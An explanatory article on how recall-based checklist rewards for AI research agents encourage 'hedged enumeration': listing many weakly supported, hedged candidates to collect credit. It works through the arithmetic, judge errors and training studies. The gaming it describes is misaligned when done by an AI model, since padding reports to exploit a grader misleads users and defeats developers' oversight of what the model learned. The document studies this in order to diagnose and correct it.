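# Listing Many Hedged Claims to Score on Recall-Based Report Rewards

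## How research reports are graded by checklist

Research agents are AI systems that search for information, read what they find and write long reports with citations. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical score (the reward) and shifts toward outputs like the ones that scored well. For reports, the reward often rises with the number of findings included from a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Unneeded or false material usually lowers the reward little or not at all, so a model can gain by hedged enumeration, which means naming many possible answers, softening each with "may" or "possibly", and getting credit for the few that match. The details of the grading explain why this practice raises the reward and why it is hard to remove without also penalizing honest uncertainty.

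### Reports with no answer key

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a typical product, in which the user types a question and an agent spends 5 to 30 minutes finding and analysing hundreds of online sources and combining them into a cited report. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a Google agent that repeatedly reasons, searches and refines before it delivers. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all had such a mode by October 2026, when the TWiT.tv podcast episode *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?* put the same hard question to all four.

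The agent is a language model run in a loop. In *DR Tulu*, an openly released research agent (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026), the model has four actions: think, call a tool such as a web search, cite, and answer. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the model's input at the next step, and the loop ends when the model selects the answer action.

Training such a model requires a score for the finished report, and the method that worked for mathematics does not work here. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could base its reward on whether a final answer matched the known correct one. Some search questions can be scored this way too. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density, to which the only answer is gallium nitride.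 It contrasts this with the questions people actually bring to research agents, such as whether social media has done society more good than harm. Two excellent reports on that question could have hardly a sentence in common, so no program can score them by comparing them with an answer key.

A developer can grade a report by asking a second language model for an overall mark from 1 to 10. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on such marks and others on checklists. On HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations, their best checklist method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than the model trained on overall marks. With a checklist, a developer can also see which items a response missed.

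### The checklist and the judge

Researchers call the checklist a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. In the most fine-grained rubrics, each criterion is a single statement that is either true or false of the response. For the social media question, one criterion in *ResearchRubrics* is that the response identifies at least five areas of society, and another is that it discusses policy or regulation in at least one of them.

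Human experts wrote all the criteria in that benchmark. One expert drafted a question and its checklist, a second sent it back for changes until satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments. The work took more than 2,800 hours and yielded 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. Training needs thousands of questions, so developers usually have a language model write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had a model derive 7 to 20 criteria per question from a reference answer. Shao and colleagues had one write criteria from search results, then add new ones during training after comparing the agent's latest reports. *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a model break a topic into sub-questions that documents could answer, then write both the research question and its criteria from that material. A different model checked the result.

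Each criterion has a weight based on its importance. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as sweeping statements about mental health without citations (−4). Gunjal and colleagues label their criteria and convert the labels to numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

A language model, the judge, then reads the response and decides whether it meets each criterion. In the basic design, the judge checks one criterion at a time and answers yes or no. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the judge checks the whole list in a single call but still gives a separate verdict for each criterion. Shao and colleagues allow half credit. How often judges make mistakes depends on the model. Sharma and colleagues compared judges' yes-or-no verdicts with those of human experts and found agreement of 0.72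 to 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Allowing half credit lowered agreement by about 0.2.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares several judges with the majority vote of three leading models. A strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the vote on 92% of criteria. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors in science were too generous. It gave credit that the majority refused in 19.8% of cases, and refused credit that the majority gave in 4.4%. Generous errors like these favor reports that mention many things.

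### The coverage reward

The verdicts still have to become one number. The usual choice is the share of the total weight that the response has earned. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $s_j$ for the verdict on it, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. With $M$ criteria on the checklist, the coverage reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j}$$

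In an invented example, a report must explain why tram ridership in a city fell between 2015 and 2019, and the checklist has four findings. Two are essential, a fare rise in 2016 and the long closure of a bridge. A cut in evening services is important, and a change in how the operator counted passengers is optional. With the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, the total is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 3.0. A report that names everything except the fare rise scores 2.0 out of 3.0, for a reward of 0.67.

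Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall mark, instead of adding up separate verdicts. This variant did best in their tests. The weighted sum is still the most common choice, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

Some checklists include both presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, and absence-based criteria, which it meets by being correct or by leaving something out. Sharma and colleagues subtract points when a response commits a listed fault, while Mahmoud and colleagues award points when it does not. Both methods require the checklist's writer to foresee the fault. Absence-based criteria are also rare in at least one popular training set, RubricHub. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 90.2% of RubricHub's criteria are presence-based and 8.6%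 are absence-based.

Developers of research agents often combine the coverage reward with others. *DeepRubric* bases 50% of the total reward on coverage, 20% on following the expected format, 20% on citation quality and 10% on sufficient use of search. The citation reward somewhat discourages unsupported claims, but coverage is still the main signal about content.

### How the score changes the model

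The standard training method in this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the judge scores each one. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues use groups of 16. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

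Suppose a group of four reports on the trams scores 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. The average is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.18, so the adjusted scores are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training pushes the model toward the last report and away from the first. If all four had scored 0.50, the model would have learned nothing from the question. Shao and colleagues similarly discard criteria on which every report in a group gets the same verdict, because those criteria don't help distinguish the reports.

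Two features of GRPO matter for hedged enumeration. It compares reports only with one another, so even a poor report can gain if it scores slightly higher on the checklist than the others in its group. In the basic version, every word of a report also receives the same adjusted score. If the highest-scoring report named one cause that matched the checklist and six that did not, training makes all seven mentions more likely.

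### Recall without precision

Such a reward measures recall but not precision, two terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the required items that a report contains, and precision is the share of the report's items that are good. In the tram example, with equal weights, one report names five causes, three of which are among the four required findings. Its recall is 3/4 and, if "good" means "on the checklist", its precision is 3/5. A second report names twenty causes, including all four required ones, so its recall is 4/4 and its precision is 4/20.

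The coverage reward is 0.75 for the first report and 1.00 for the second. It equals recall in both cases, and it has to. The denominator of the formula is the total weight of the checklist, which someone fixed before the model wrote a word. The number of claims in the report appears nowhere. With unequal weights the reward is a weighted recall, and Ryu and colleagues accordingly call it "rubric recall". Precision could fall from 4/20 to 4/200 without moving it, as long as the judge still found the four matches and no absence-based criterion covered the rest. (An F-score, which combines the two measures, would register the fall.)

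"Good" has to be defined each time, because the obvious definition, matching the checklist, is unfair. The first tram report named two causes that are not on the checklist, and one of them may be a real cause that the expert did not think of. If "good" means "true", that cause counts in the report's favour, but so does any true but useless sentence about trams. Ryu and colleagues count a sentence only if it is factually correct and contributes to something on the checklist.

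Sharma and colleagues report that Gemini's research agent produced 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's produced 31, 90% of them accurate. Gemini therefore had roughly 21 faulty citations, compared with about 3 for Perplexity. Gemini also met more of the checklist, 68% against 57%. The two products differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot prove that breadth caused the higher score, but the ranking is what we would expect from a measure of recall.

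### Hedged enumeration, breadth and doubt

A hedge is wording that weakens a writer's commitment to a claim: "may", "possibly", "could have contributed", or "A or B" where the writer does not choose. A candidate is an answer, cause or claim that the writer thinks might be among those required. Hedged enumeration puts the two together, listing many weakly held candidates with hedges so that some of them meet the checklist. On the trams it might read:

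> The decline may reflect the 2016 fare rise or competition from ride-hailing apps.
> The bridge closure, cheaper petrol or an ageing population could also have contributed.
> The evening cuts, new cycle lanes or a change in how passengers were counted may have played a part.

These lines contain eight candidates and all four required findings. A judge that accepts a hedged mention would give them the full reward, although a reader would learn almost nothing from them about why ridership fell. Much depends on the criterion's wording, because the lines plainly meet "Mentions the 2016 fare rise", but a strict judge would not accept them for "Concludes that the 2016 fare rise was a main cause". The incentive for bare mentions is measurable even before any training. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 medical cases, naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the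 reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless test did not lower it.

A report can have good reason to list many causes. If the question asks for every explanation that transport researchers have proposed, even eight may be too few. Such breadth is honest when the writer would have a reason to include each entry even if nobody were counting matches. In the example above, though, the report includes the petrol price and the cycle lanes because they are the sort of thing that might be on the checklist.

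Hedging is not necessarily a fault either. Suppose the fare rise and the bridge closure happened in the same month, and no data can separate their effects. Then "the fare rise or the bridge closure" is the correct conclusion, and a report that picked one would be worse. A report that hedges honestly uses firmer wording where the evidence is stronger, and it can explain why a question remains open. In hedged enumeration, the report uses the same "may" for the well-documented fare rise and the guess about cycle lanes, so the wording doesn't show the reader which claim has better support.

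It can be hard to tell from a single report which of these it shows. Models also hedge badly for reasons unrelated to checklists; when OpenAI launched its research agent, it conceded that the agent often failed to convey uncertainty accurately. An uninformative "may" is therefore weak evidence that a coverage reward caused it. Better evidence comes from comparing the trained model with its base model (the same model before the reinforcement learning in question) and checking whether the number of poorly supported candidates rose along with the reward.

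## How one more hedged candidate raises the score

A short calculation shows what a single extra candidate is worth to the agent. Write $w$ for the weight of the finding that the candidate might match, and $W$ for the total weight of the checklist. Let $p$ be the chance that the candidate is one of the required findings, and $h$ the chance that the judge credits a matching finding when the report only hedges it. If the candidate is on the checklist and the judge accepts the mention, the reward rises by $w/W$. Both things happen with probability $p \times h$, so the expected gain is

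$$\Delta = \frac{w\,p\,h}{W}$$

Suppose the agent writing about the trams thinks there is a 50% chance that the checklist includes the cut in evening services, which has a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 3.0. If the judge accepts 80% of hedged mentions, writing that the cut "may have played a part" raises the expected reward by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 3.0, or about 0.09.

None of these quantities can be negative, so the gain can't be either. It is zero if the candidate has no chance of matching or the judge never accepts a hedge. The report with the highest expected reward therefore names every candidate that has any chance of matching, until it runs out of space. This holds even if one candidate's being right changes the odds of another, because expected values still add up. It assumes that no absence-based criterion covers the candidate and that the extra mention doesn't reduce the credit the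 report would otherwise get.

The probability $p$ is the chance that a candidate is on the checklist, whether or not it is true. An agent that maximizes this reward is therefore trying to guess what the checklist's author wrote down. A real cause that the author overlooked has a $p$ of zero, while a popular but mistaken explanation can have a high $p$ if the author believed it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a related argument about effort. Each criterion adds a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so the easiest criteria give the most reward for the effort. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add the same amount as a reminder to stay hydrated. The paper presents this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where training ends up, and the same caution applies to the formula above. A model need not calculate $p$ or $h$, because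 training makes whatever scored well more likely.

### Twelve candidates for an outage

Suppose a payment service failed for three hours, and a user asks a research agent why. The checklist has four required causes of equal weight. The agent has found twelve candidates, including all four required causes. An expired security certificate and a faulty configuration change each have a 0.9 chance of being required. An overloaded database and a disabled alarm each have a 0.6 chance. The other eight each have a 0.125 chance, and include a cut cable, a memory leak, a backup server that never started, and a backup server that started but then ran out of memory. The twelve probabilities add up to 4 because exactly four of the candidates are required.

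If the judge accepts every hedged mention ($h = 1$), a report naming only the top two candidates gets 1.8 of the 4 possible matches on average, a recall of 0.45. Naming the top four raises the average to 3 matches, and naming all twelve raises it to 4. Precision, the share of named causes that are on the checklist, falls as the report names more candidates.

| Causes named | Expected recall, h = 1 | Expected recall, h = 0.8 | Expected precision |
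|---|---|---|---|
| Top two | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Top four | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| All twelve | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

On average, the eight unlikely candidates include one required cause and seven wrong guesses. The coverage reward adds 0.25 for the match and subtracts nothing for the seven misses.

With $h = 0.8$, every recall figure shrinks by a fifth and the order stays the same. The agent can score higher by hedging only the eight long shots. If it states the top four firmly and the judge accepts all firm matches, those four contribute 0.75 to recall. The hedged long shots bring the total to 0.95.

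Hedging doesn't raise the score by itself here. Whenever $h$ is below 1, the agent would score higher by asserting all twelve causes without hedges. But hedges make a long list easier to write. With "may", a report can name both faults in the backup server without an obvious contradiction. Hedges also give some protection if the checklist penalizes false statements, because "the cable may have failed" is not strictly false. And a model that already hedges its weak guesses can include more of them without changing its style.

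The same arithmetic shows that this reward gives an agent little reason to check an unlikely candidate it has already listed. Deleting the candidate if it is wrong doesn't change the score, so checking helps only if the candidate is right and the agent can state it firmly. At $h = 0.8$, checking raises the expected score by 0.2 × 0.125 / 4, or about 0.006. Listing another unlikely candidate without checking it raises the expected score by 0.025, four times as much.

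### How training picks the longest list

Suppose a GRPO group contains three reports on the outage that name two, four and twelve causes, and each receives its expected reward. With $h = 1$, the rewards are 0.45, 0.75 and 1.00. Their average is 0.73 and their standard deviation is 0.22, so the adjusted scores are about −1.3, +0.1 and +1.2. Training then makes the model more likely to list twelve causes and less likely to list two.

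With $h = 0.8$ the rewards are 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80, and the adjusted scores come out exactly the same. Every reward has shrunk by a fifth, but so has the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In this simplified picture, a judge that rejects one hedged mention in five doesn't weaken the push toward longer lists, as long as all the reports hedge to the same degree. (In real training the rejections would add some noise.)

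Actual rewards depend on which guesses turn out to be right, but training still favors the extra guess. Suppose $h = 1$ again, and three reports in a group of four name the same eleven causes while the fourth adds the last long shot. On seven questions out of eight, the extra guess is wrong, so all four reports score 1.00 and the model learns nothing from comparing them. On the eighth, the guess is right, so the shorter lists score 0.75 and the longest scores 1.00. The adjusted scores are −0.6 for each shorter list and +1.7 for the longest. Across many such questions, the model gets some pushes toward the extra guess and none against it. The size of each push doesn't depend on how much the guess adds to the reward. If the checklist had forty findings instead of four, one extra match would raise the reward by only 0.025, but the adjusted scores would still be −0.6 and +1.7.

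### Criterion wording

As with the fare rise in the tram example, $h$ depends largely on whether a criterion requires a mention or a conclusion. "An expired certificate may have contributed" meets "Mentions the expired certificate" but not "Identifies the expired certificate as the main cause". Many criteria fall between the two, such as "Identifies the expired certificate as a cause", where two careful judges could disagree.

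Some common advice on writing checklists leads to the weaker wording. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends putting only one statement in each criterion, so that a partly correct answer can earn partial credit. Its example of a bad criterion is "Includes the Greek alphabet and states that it has 24 letters", which it splits in two, making "Includes the Greek alphabet" a criterion by itself. It makes an exception when neither part is useful alone, such as a longitude without a latitude. For the outage, someone following this advice might split "Identifies the expired certificate and explains how it stopped payments" into two criteria, which would give a bare guess half the credit.

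*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tells checklist writers that a checklist must not merely test whether a response mentions A or B. It calls for criteria on the connections within a response, such as whether its causal links hold and whether the intermediate steps support the final result. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives an example of a faulty checklist for a recommendation, which awards 5 points for at least ten pros and 5 for at least ten cons, without checking for relevance or duplication. An agent could earn all ten points by listing twenty trivial considerations. In the guide's example of a sound checklist, each of five study tips earns its point only if it differs from the others and includes a concrete example of how to apply it.

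The editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows the effect of such differences. Naming an item without analysis gained 7.3 points on medical questions, 2.4 in general dialogue and 1.3 in writing tasks, but lost 0.8 in science. In science, 195 of 300 edits left the reward unchanged because the criteria required work such as deriving a threshold energy from a physical law. The science checklists were also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria per question compared with 27 to 32 elsewhere, which confounds the comparison. Even in science, adding real content that nobody had requested gained 10.8 points, so the more demanding criteria still rewarded length.

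One reason developers don't use demanding criteria everywhere is that judges apply them less consistently. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two models judge reports by three research agents on 65 questions, with 931 criteria in all. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about enumeration and depth. A developer who wants stable rewards therefore has a reason to prefer criteria that a list can meet.

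### Contradictions that no verdict covers

At most one of the two backup-server candidates can be true, but a report that names both might still lose no points, because the judge decides each criterion separately. Rao and Callison-Burch's software calls the judge separately for each criterion so that its assessment of one doesn't influence its verdict on another. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* that such verdicts also carry no indication of confidence.

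On each call, the judge can read the entire report, including the contradiction, but it decides about only one finding. If the criterion is "States that the backup server never started", the judge can find that sentence and answer yes. It is never asked whether the report also claims the opposite.

Pan and colleagues try to estimate the judge's confidence by putting each criterion to it under six differently worded instructions, and they give the criterion less weight if the answers vary. This should help with criteria that are hard to judge. It would do little about hedged enumeration, because a judge can be quite sure under all six wordings that the report mentions a memory leak, even though it is uncertain whether the leak caused anything.

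Sometimes the criteria in a checklist contradict each other, so a report can earn the full reward only by contradicting itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a language model to reorganize checklists and warns it in the instructions that some criteria may be mutually exclusive or wrong.

Separate verdicts on each criterion also help explain why bare names raise the score at all. The edit that gained 7.3 points in medicine under separate verdicts lowered the reward by 0.3 points when the judge used the same criteria but gave credit only if a whole group of related ones was satisfied. When the judge read the same complete checklist and gave one overall mark, the edit gained 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

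### What the judge's instructions leave out

Judge prompts vary in how well they guard against guesses. The prompt used by Mahmoud and colleagues requires every part of a criterion to hold, which would stop a report from earning credit for half a finding, but it has no rule about hedged or contradictory statements. It also says that if a criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the response need not cover all the examples. A report that names just one measure therefore meets a criterion that begins "Mentions practical ways to reduce household electricity use such as" and then lists three. This exception raises $p$ rather than $h$, because several guesses can match the same criterion.

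*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tells its judge to be strict and to treat each criterion independently, but again gives no rule for hedges. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge that, under criteria for general quality, extra content raises the score only if it is correct, relevant, not redundant and suitably scoped, and actually helps meet the criterion. The judge must also not penalize a short response that meets the criterion well. But the judge may not add its own criteria, so a stray guess that falls under no criterion still doesn't lower the score.

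The clearest rules come from law exams, where examiners have long dealt with students who argue both sides. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, proposes that a judge must not pick the highest-scoring line of argument from a contradictory answer. A human examiner should resolve the contradiction, however confident the judge is. Nagl also proposes that the judge quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program check that the quotation is genuine. A genuine quotation may still not deserve credit, because a student may state a rule only to reject it. Similarly, a research report that says "Engineers first suspected a cut cable, but the logs ruled it out" mentions the cable without claiming that it was the cause. Nagl also warns that giving credit for bare results rewards guessing. These rules are proposals for future graders, and if a person had to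 settle every contradiction in thousands of training reports, developers would lose some of the savings from automatic judging.

### Tests of judges on hedged answers

The most direct evidence on $h$ comes from short factual questions. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used answers to trivia and search questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o inserted common hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", without changing the substance, and human annotators checked the edits. Five models judged each answer against a reference. The table shows the results for 844 correct GPT-4 answers. The last column is the acceptance rate with hedges divided by the rate without them, which is a rough estimate of $h$.

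| Judge | Accepted, no hedge | Accepted, hedged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 1.02 |

Most of the judges penalized hedges, but by very different amounts, and GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more answers with hedges than without. The outage example uses GPT-4o's ratio of 0.8, but the same model's ratio was 0.93 on answers from another chatbot. Hedges hardly affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on the plain answers and 87.0% on the hedged ones.

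Hedges could count against an answer much more when a judge compared it directly with another. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when neither answer contained a hedge. After the experimenters added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8%. Training on such comparisons might therefore discourage hedging, including honest hedging, but checklist training doesn't normally compare reports this way.

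It is unclear how far these results carry over to research reports. Each hedged answer in the experiment committed to one answer, so the judges never graded "A or B" or a list of twelve. They also judged whether an answer was correct, not whether a report mentioned something, so a criterion that begins "Mentions" probably gives a higher $h$ than the values in the table. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may behave differently. There appears to be no equivalent test on report checklists for hedged or contradictory statements. In the legal literature, Nagl found no automatic grader that anyone had tested with alternative lines of argument.

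There is some indirect evidence that models can learn to exploit a judge by offering it several options. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to write a person's side of a conversation, with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, as the judge. One trick the models learned was to add alternative lines of dialogue in parentheses. This worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training. Judges can also miss surplus material. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical education study in which ChatGPT could not identify incorrect statements or irrelevant content in students' answers. Both findings concern weak or older judges, so they apply more to cheap training setups than to the best judges available.

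### What holds the list back

A coverage reward does not always produce endless lists, even without a special remedy. The simplest restraint is a length limit, since each guess takes up space that the agent could use for something else. But guesses are short. Mahmoud and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues both cap responses at about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 1,500 English words, and the eight unlikely guesses about the outage would fit into a hundred words. If the criteria only require mentions, a tight limit may even make the problem worse, because the agent can save space by dropping explanations and keeping the names.

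In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the token limit from 8,192 to 4,096 made medical answers 42% shorter but lowered coverage only from 32.1 to 30.4. On separate physician-written criteria for whether the advice suited the patient, the shorter answers scored 27.1, the longer ones 26.0, and the base model 54.1. The standard setup already had a length penalty, which began at 4,096 tokens and subtracted up to half a point of reward. The average answer still grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, which is roughly 2,900 tokens at four characters per token and too short to trigger the penalty.

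Absence-based criteria can make a guess lower the score. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert checklists for finance and law, has one that subtracts points if a response discusses Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. This works for tempting, predictable mistakes, but few checklist authors would anticipate the cut cable, the memory leak and every other wrong guess about the outage. Hedges may also weaken the penalty, since a judge might decide that "the cable may have failed" doesn't meet the description "Claims that a cable failed".

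A general criterion against padding removes the need to predict each guess, but the judge has to recognize padding. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash to classify the length of chatbot responses, it identified 70% of those that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

Strict wording lowers $h$. Suppose every criterion for the outage read "Concludes that X was a cause", and the judge applied it so carefully that $h$ fell to 0.2. The eight long shots would then add 0.05 to the expected reward instead of 0.25. The agent could recover the full 0.25 by asserting all eight causes as facts, which would leave the reader worse off. A report that hedged a cause because the evidence was inconclusive would also lose credit, even though its hedge was accurate.

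## What happens when models are trained or tested on coverage

If the arithmetic is right, training on a coverage reward should produce longer answers with more surplus material. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran the most detailed check of this so far. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on checklists from RubricHub, using about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. For each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The model answered from memory, without searching, so it produced long answers rather than research reports, but the reward has the same form as the one developers use for research agents.

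### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the model answer the same 300 test questions in its field. They recorded which criteria the training judge accepted now but not 25 steps earlier. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then judged the same answers against those criteria. A new acceptance counted as an error only if all three models rejected it, so the shares below probably understate the problem.

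| Training judge | Newly won credits rejected, medicine | Newly won credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in the weak judge's medical run, about two of every three new credits were wrong. The panel's score for that model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept climbing. Larger models didn't help. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began with about 39% of new credits rejected, and that share rose by about 25 points in each.

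The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts. The strong training judge scored 80 on the same test, and the weak one scored 75 to 76. The panel may therefore have been wrong to refuse some of the credits under the strong judge. Panel mistakes are a much less plausible explanation for the steep rise under the weak judge.

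To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 describe the fault in each of the 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fall into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them.
- In 34.6% the judge gave credit for something that the answer left unsaid, such as a claim it only implied or a reason it never gave.
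- In 29.4% the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related concept or just the right general topic.

Suppose a checklist for the payment outage includes "Explains how the expired certificate stopped payments". A judge could wrongly accept an answer that names the certificate without explaining its effect, or one that only remarks on security problems in general. Both mistakes give more credit to the short, unexplained entries that fill a list of candidates.

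None of the types in this classification concerns hedged wording. The closest is a claim that lacks a qualifier the criterion required, which is the opposite fault. The results support the idea that judges give too much credit for brief mentions, but they don't measure how often a judge accepts a claim hedged with "may have".

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model collected more of the same kinds of undeserved credit and doesn't seem to have learned a trick specific to one judge.

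### Higher checklist scores and worse answers

The medical run with the strong judge matters most for hedged enumeration, because the judge made relatively few mistakes in that run. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the base model's on the same 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it graded by the checklist, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without seeing the checklist.

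Without the checklist, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, a score of 5 meant one or two minor errors and a score of 3 meant three or four errors, so a fall of 0.85 is roughly one more error per answer. Each of the three panel members recorded a fall.

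The panel's instructions may have widened the gap. Judges were told to score a response that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes exactly the behaviour under study, so the 78.4% figure shouldn't be taken as a neutral reader's preference. This is less of a problem for the separate ratings, which show the loss of accuracy and the loss of concision as two different numbers.

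The other three runs point in the same direction, though this comparison used only GPT-5.4. Training with a stronger judge reduced the loss but didn't remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with its base model.

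The contents of the checklists offer an explanation. The count of RubricHub's criteria cited earlier comes from this study, in which the researchers classified 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight. Over training, the share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

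The model improved most on the criteria that were easiest to meet. It met 25.6% of the criteria for safety disclaimers before training and 60.4% after, which it could do by adding stock advice to see a doctor. The share met rose by 23.4 points for criteria that ask for a topic to be mentioned, 18.1 for those that ask for a list of named items, and 12.5 for those that ask for a specific assertion.

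In a side experiment, the researchers put the medical checklist in the base model's instructions, and the panel scored its answers 0.75. Without the checklist, the same model scored 0.25, and training with the weak judge never raised that above 0.38. The untrained model could evidently write most of the required content on request, but without the checklist it lacked information about which content was required. A model that cannot see the checklist can make up for some of that by guessing widely.

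### More claims, and more false ones

The medical answers nearly tripled in average length during training, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. They also contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones.

To see how these changes related to the checklist, Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 questions through eight stages of training and compared each question only with itself. Pooling the questions would have misleadingly linked high scores with accuracy, because hard questions produce both low checklist scores and many errors. Within a question, answers that met more presence-based criteria also made more claims (a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the checklist score (−0.01).

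In an invented example of that last figure, an answer grows from 20 claims with 2 errors to 60 claims with 6 errors. The reader meets three times as many errors, but the share of claims that are wrong stays at 10%. Hedged enumeration should raise that share as the score rises, because a model that has used its best candidates must add worse and worse ones. The share did not rise in these data. The simplest reading is that the model mostly added ordinary medical information, about as accurate as what was already there.

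One weakness of that reading is that a count of incorrect claims can miss hedged guesses, which are rarely strictly false. Counting hedged claims, or claims that answer the user's question, would have been a more direct test.

The researchers warn that the link between presence-based checklists and worse answers is correlational. They didn't change the balance of a checklist and retrain, and they ran each of the four setups only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the results. When they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence-based criteria hold 76.1% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. They regard the smaller drop as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced checklists. But they tested the same models, trained on RubricHub, and the panel rated the answers without any checklist. The smaller drop must therefore come from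 the questions or from how the models respond to them, so it doesn't show what training on balanced checklists would do.

### Keeping the criteria and changing the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to testing the cause. The medical training raised the model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its score on the physicians' criteria by more than half. The same pattern appeared in every repetition and in a model twice the size.

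The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts became a reward, so that a criterion earned credit only if the answer also met the others in its group. This recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the same collection, without reinforcement learning, left it scoring above the base model. Adding up separate credits therefore causes at least part of the damage in medicine.

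A trained model's answer may contain the key advice but bury it. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not get lost in verbose text. In another answer, the instruction to call the US emergency number first appeared after 2,165 characters. Burying advice this way could harm a parent even if every sentence were true and unhedged.

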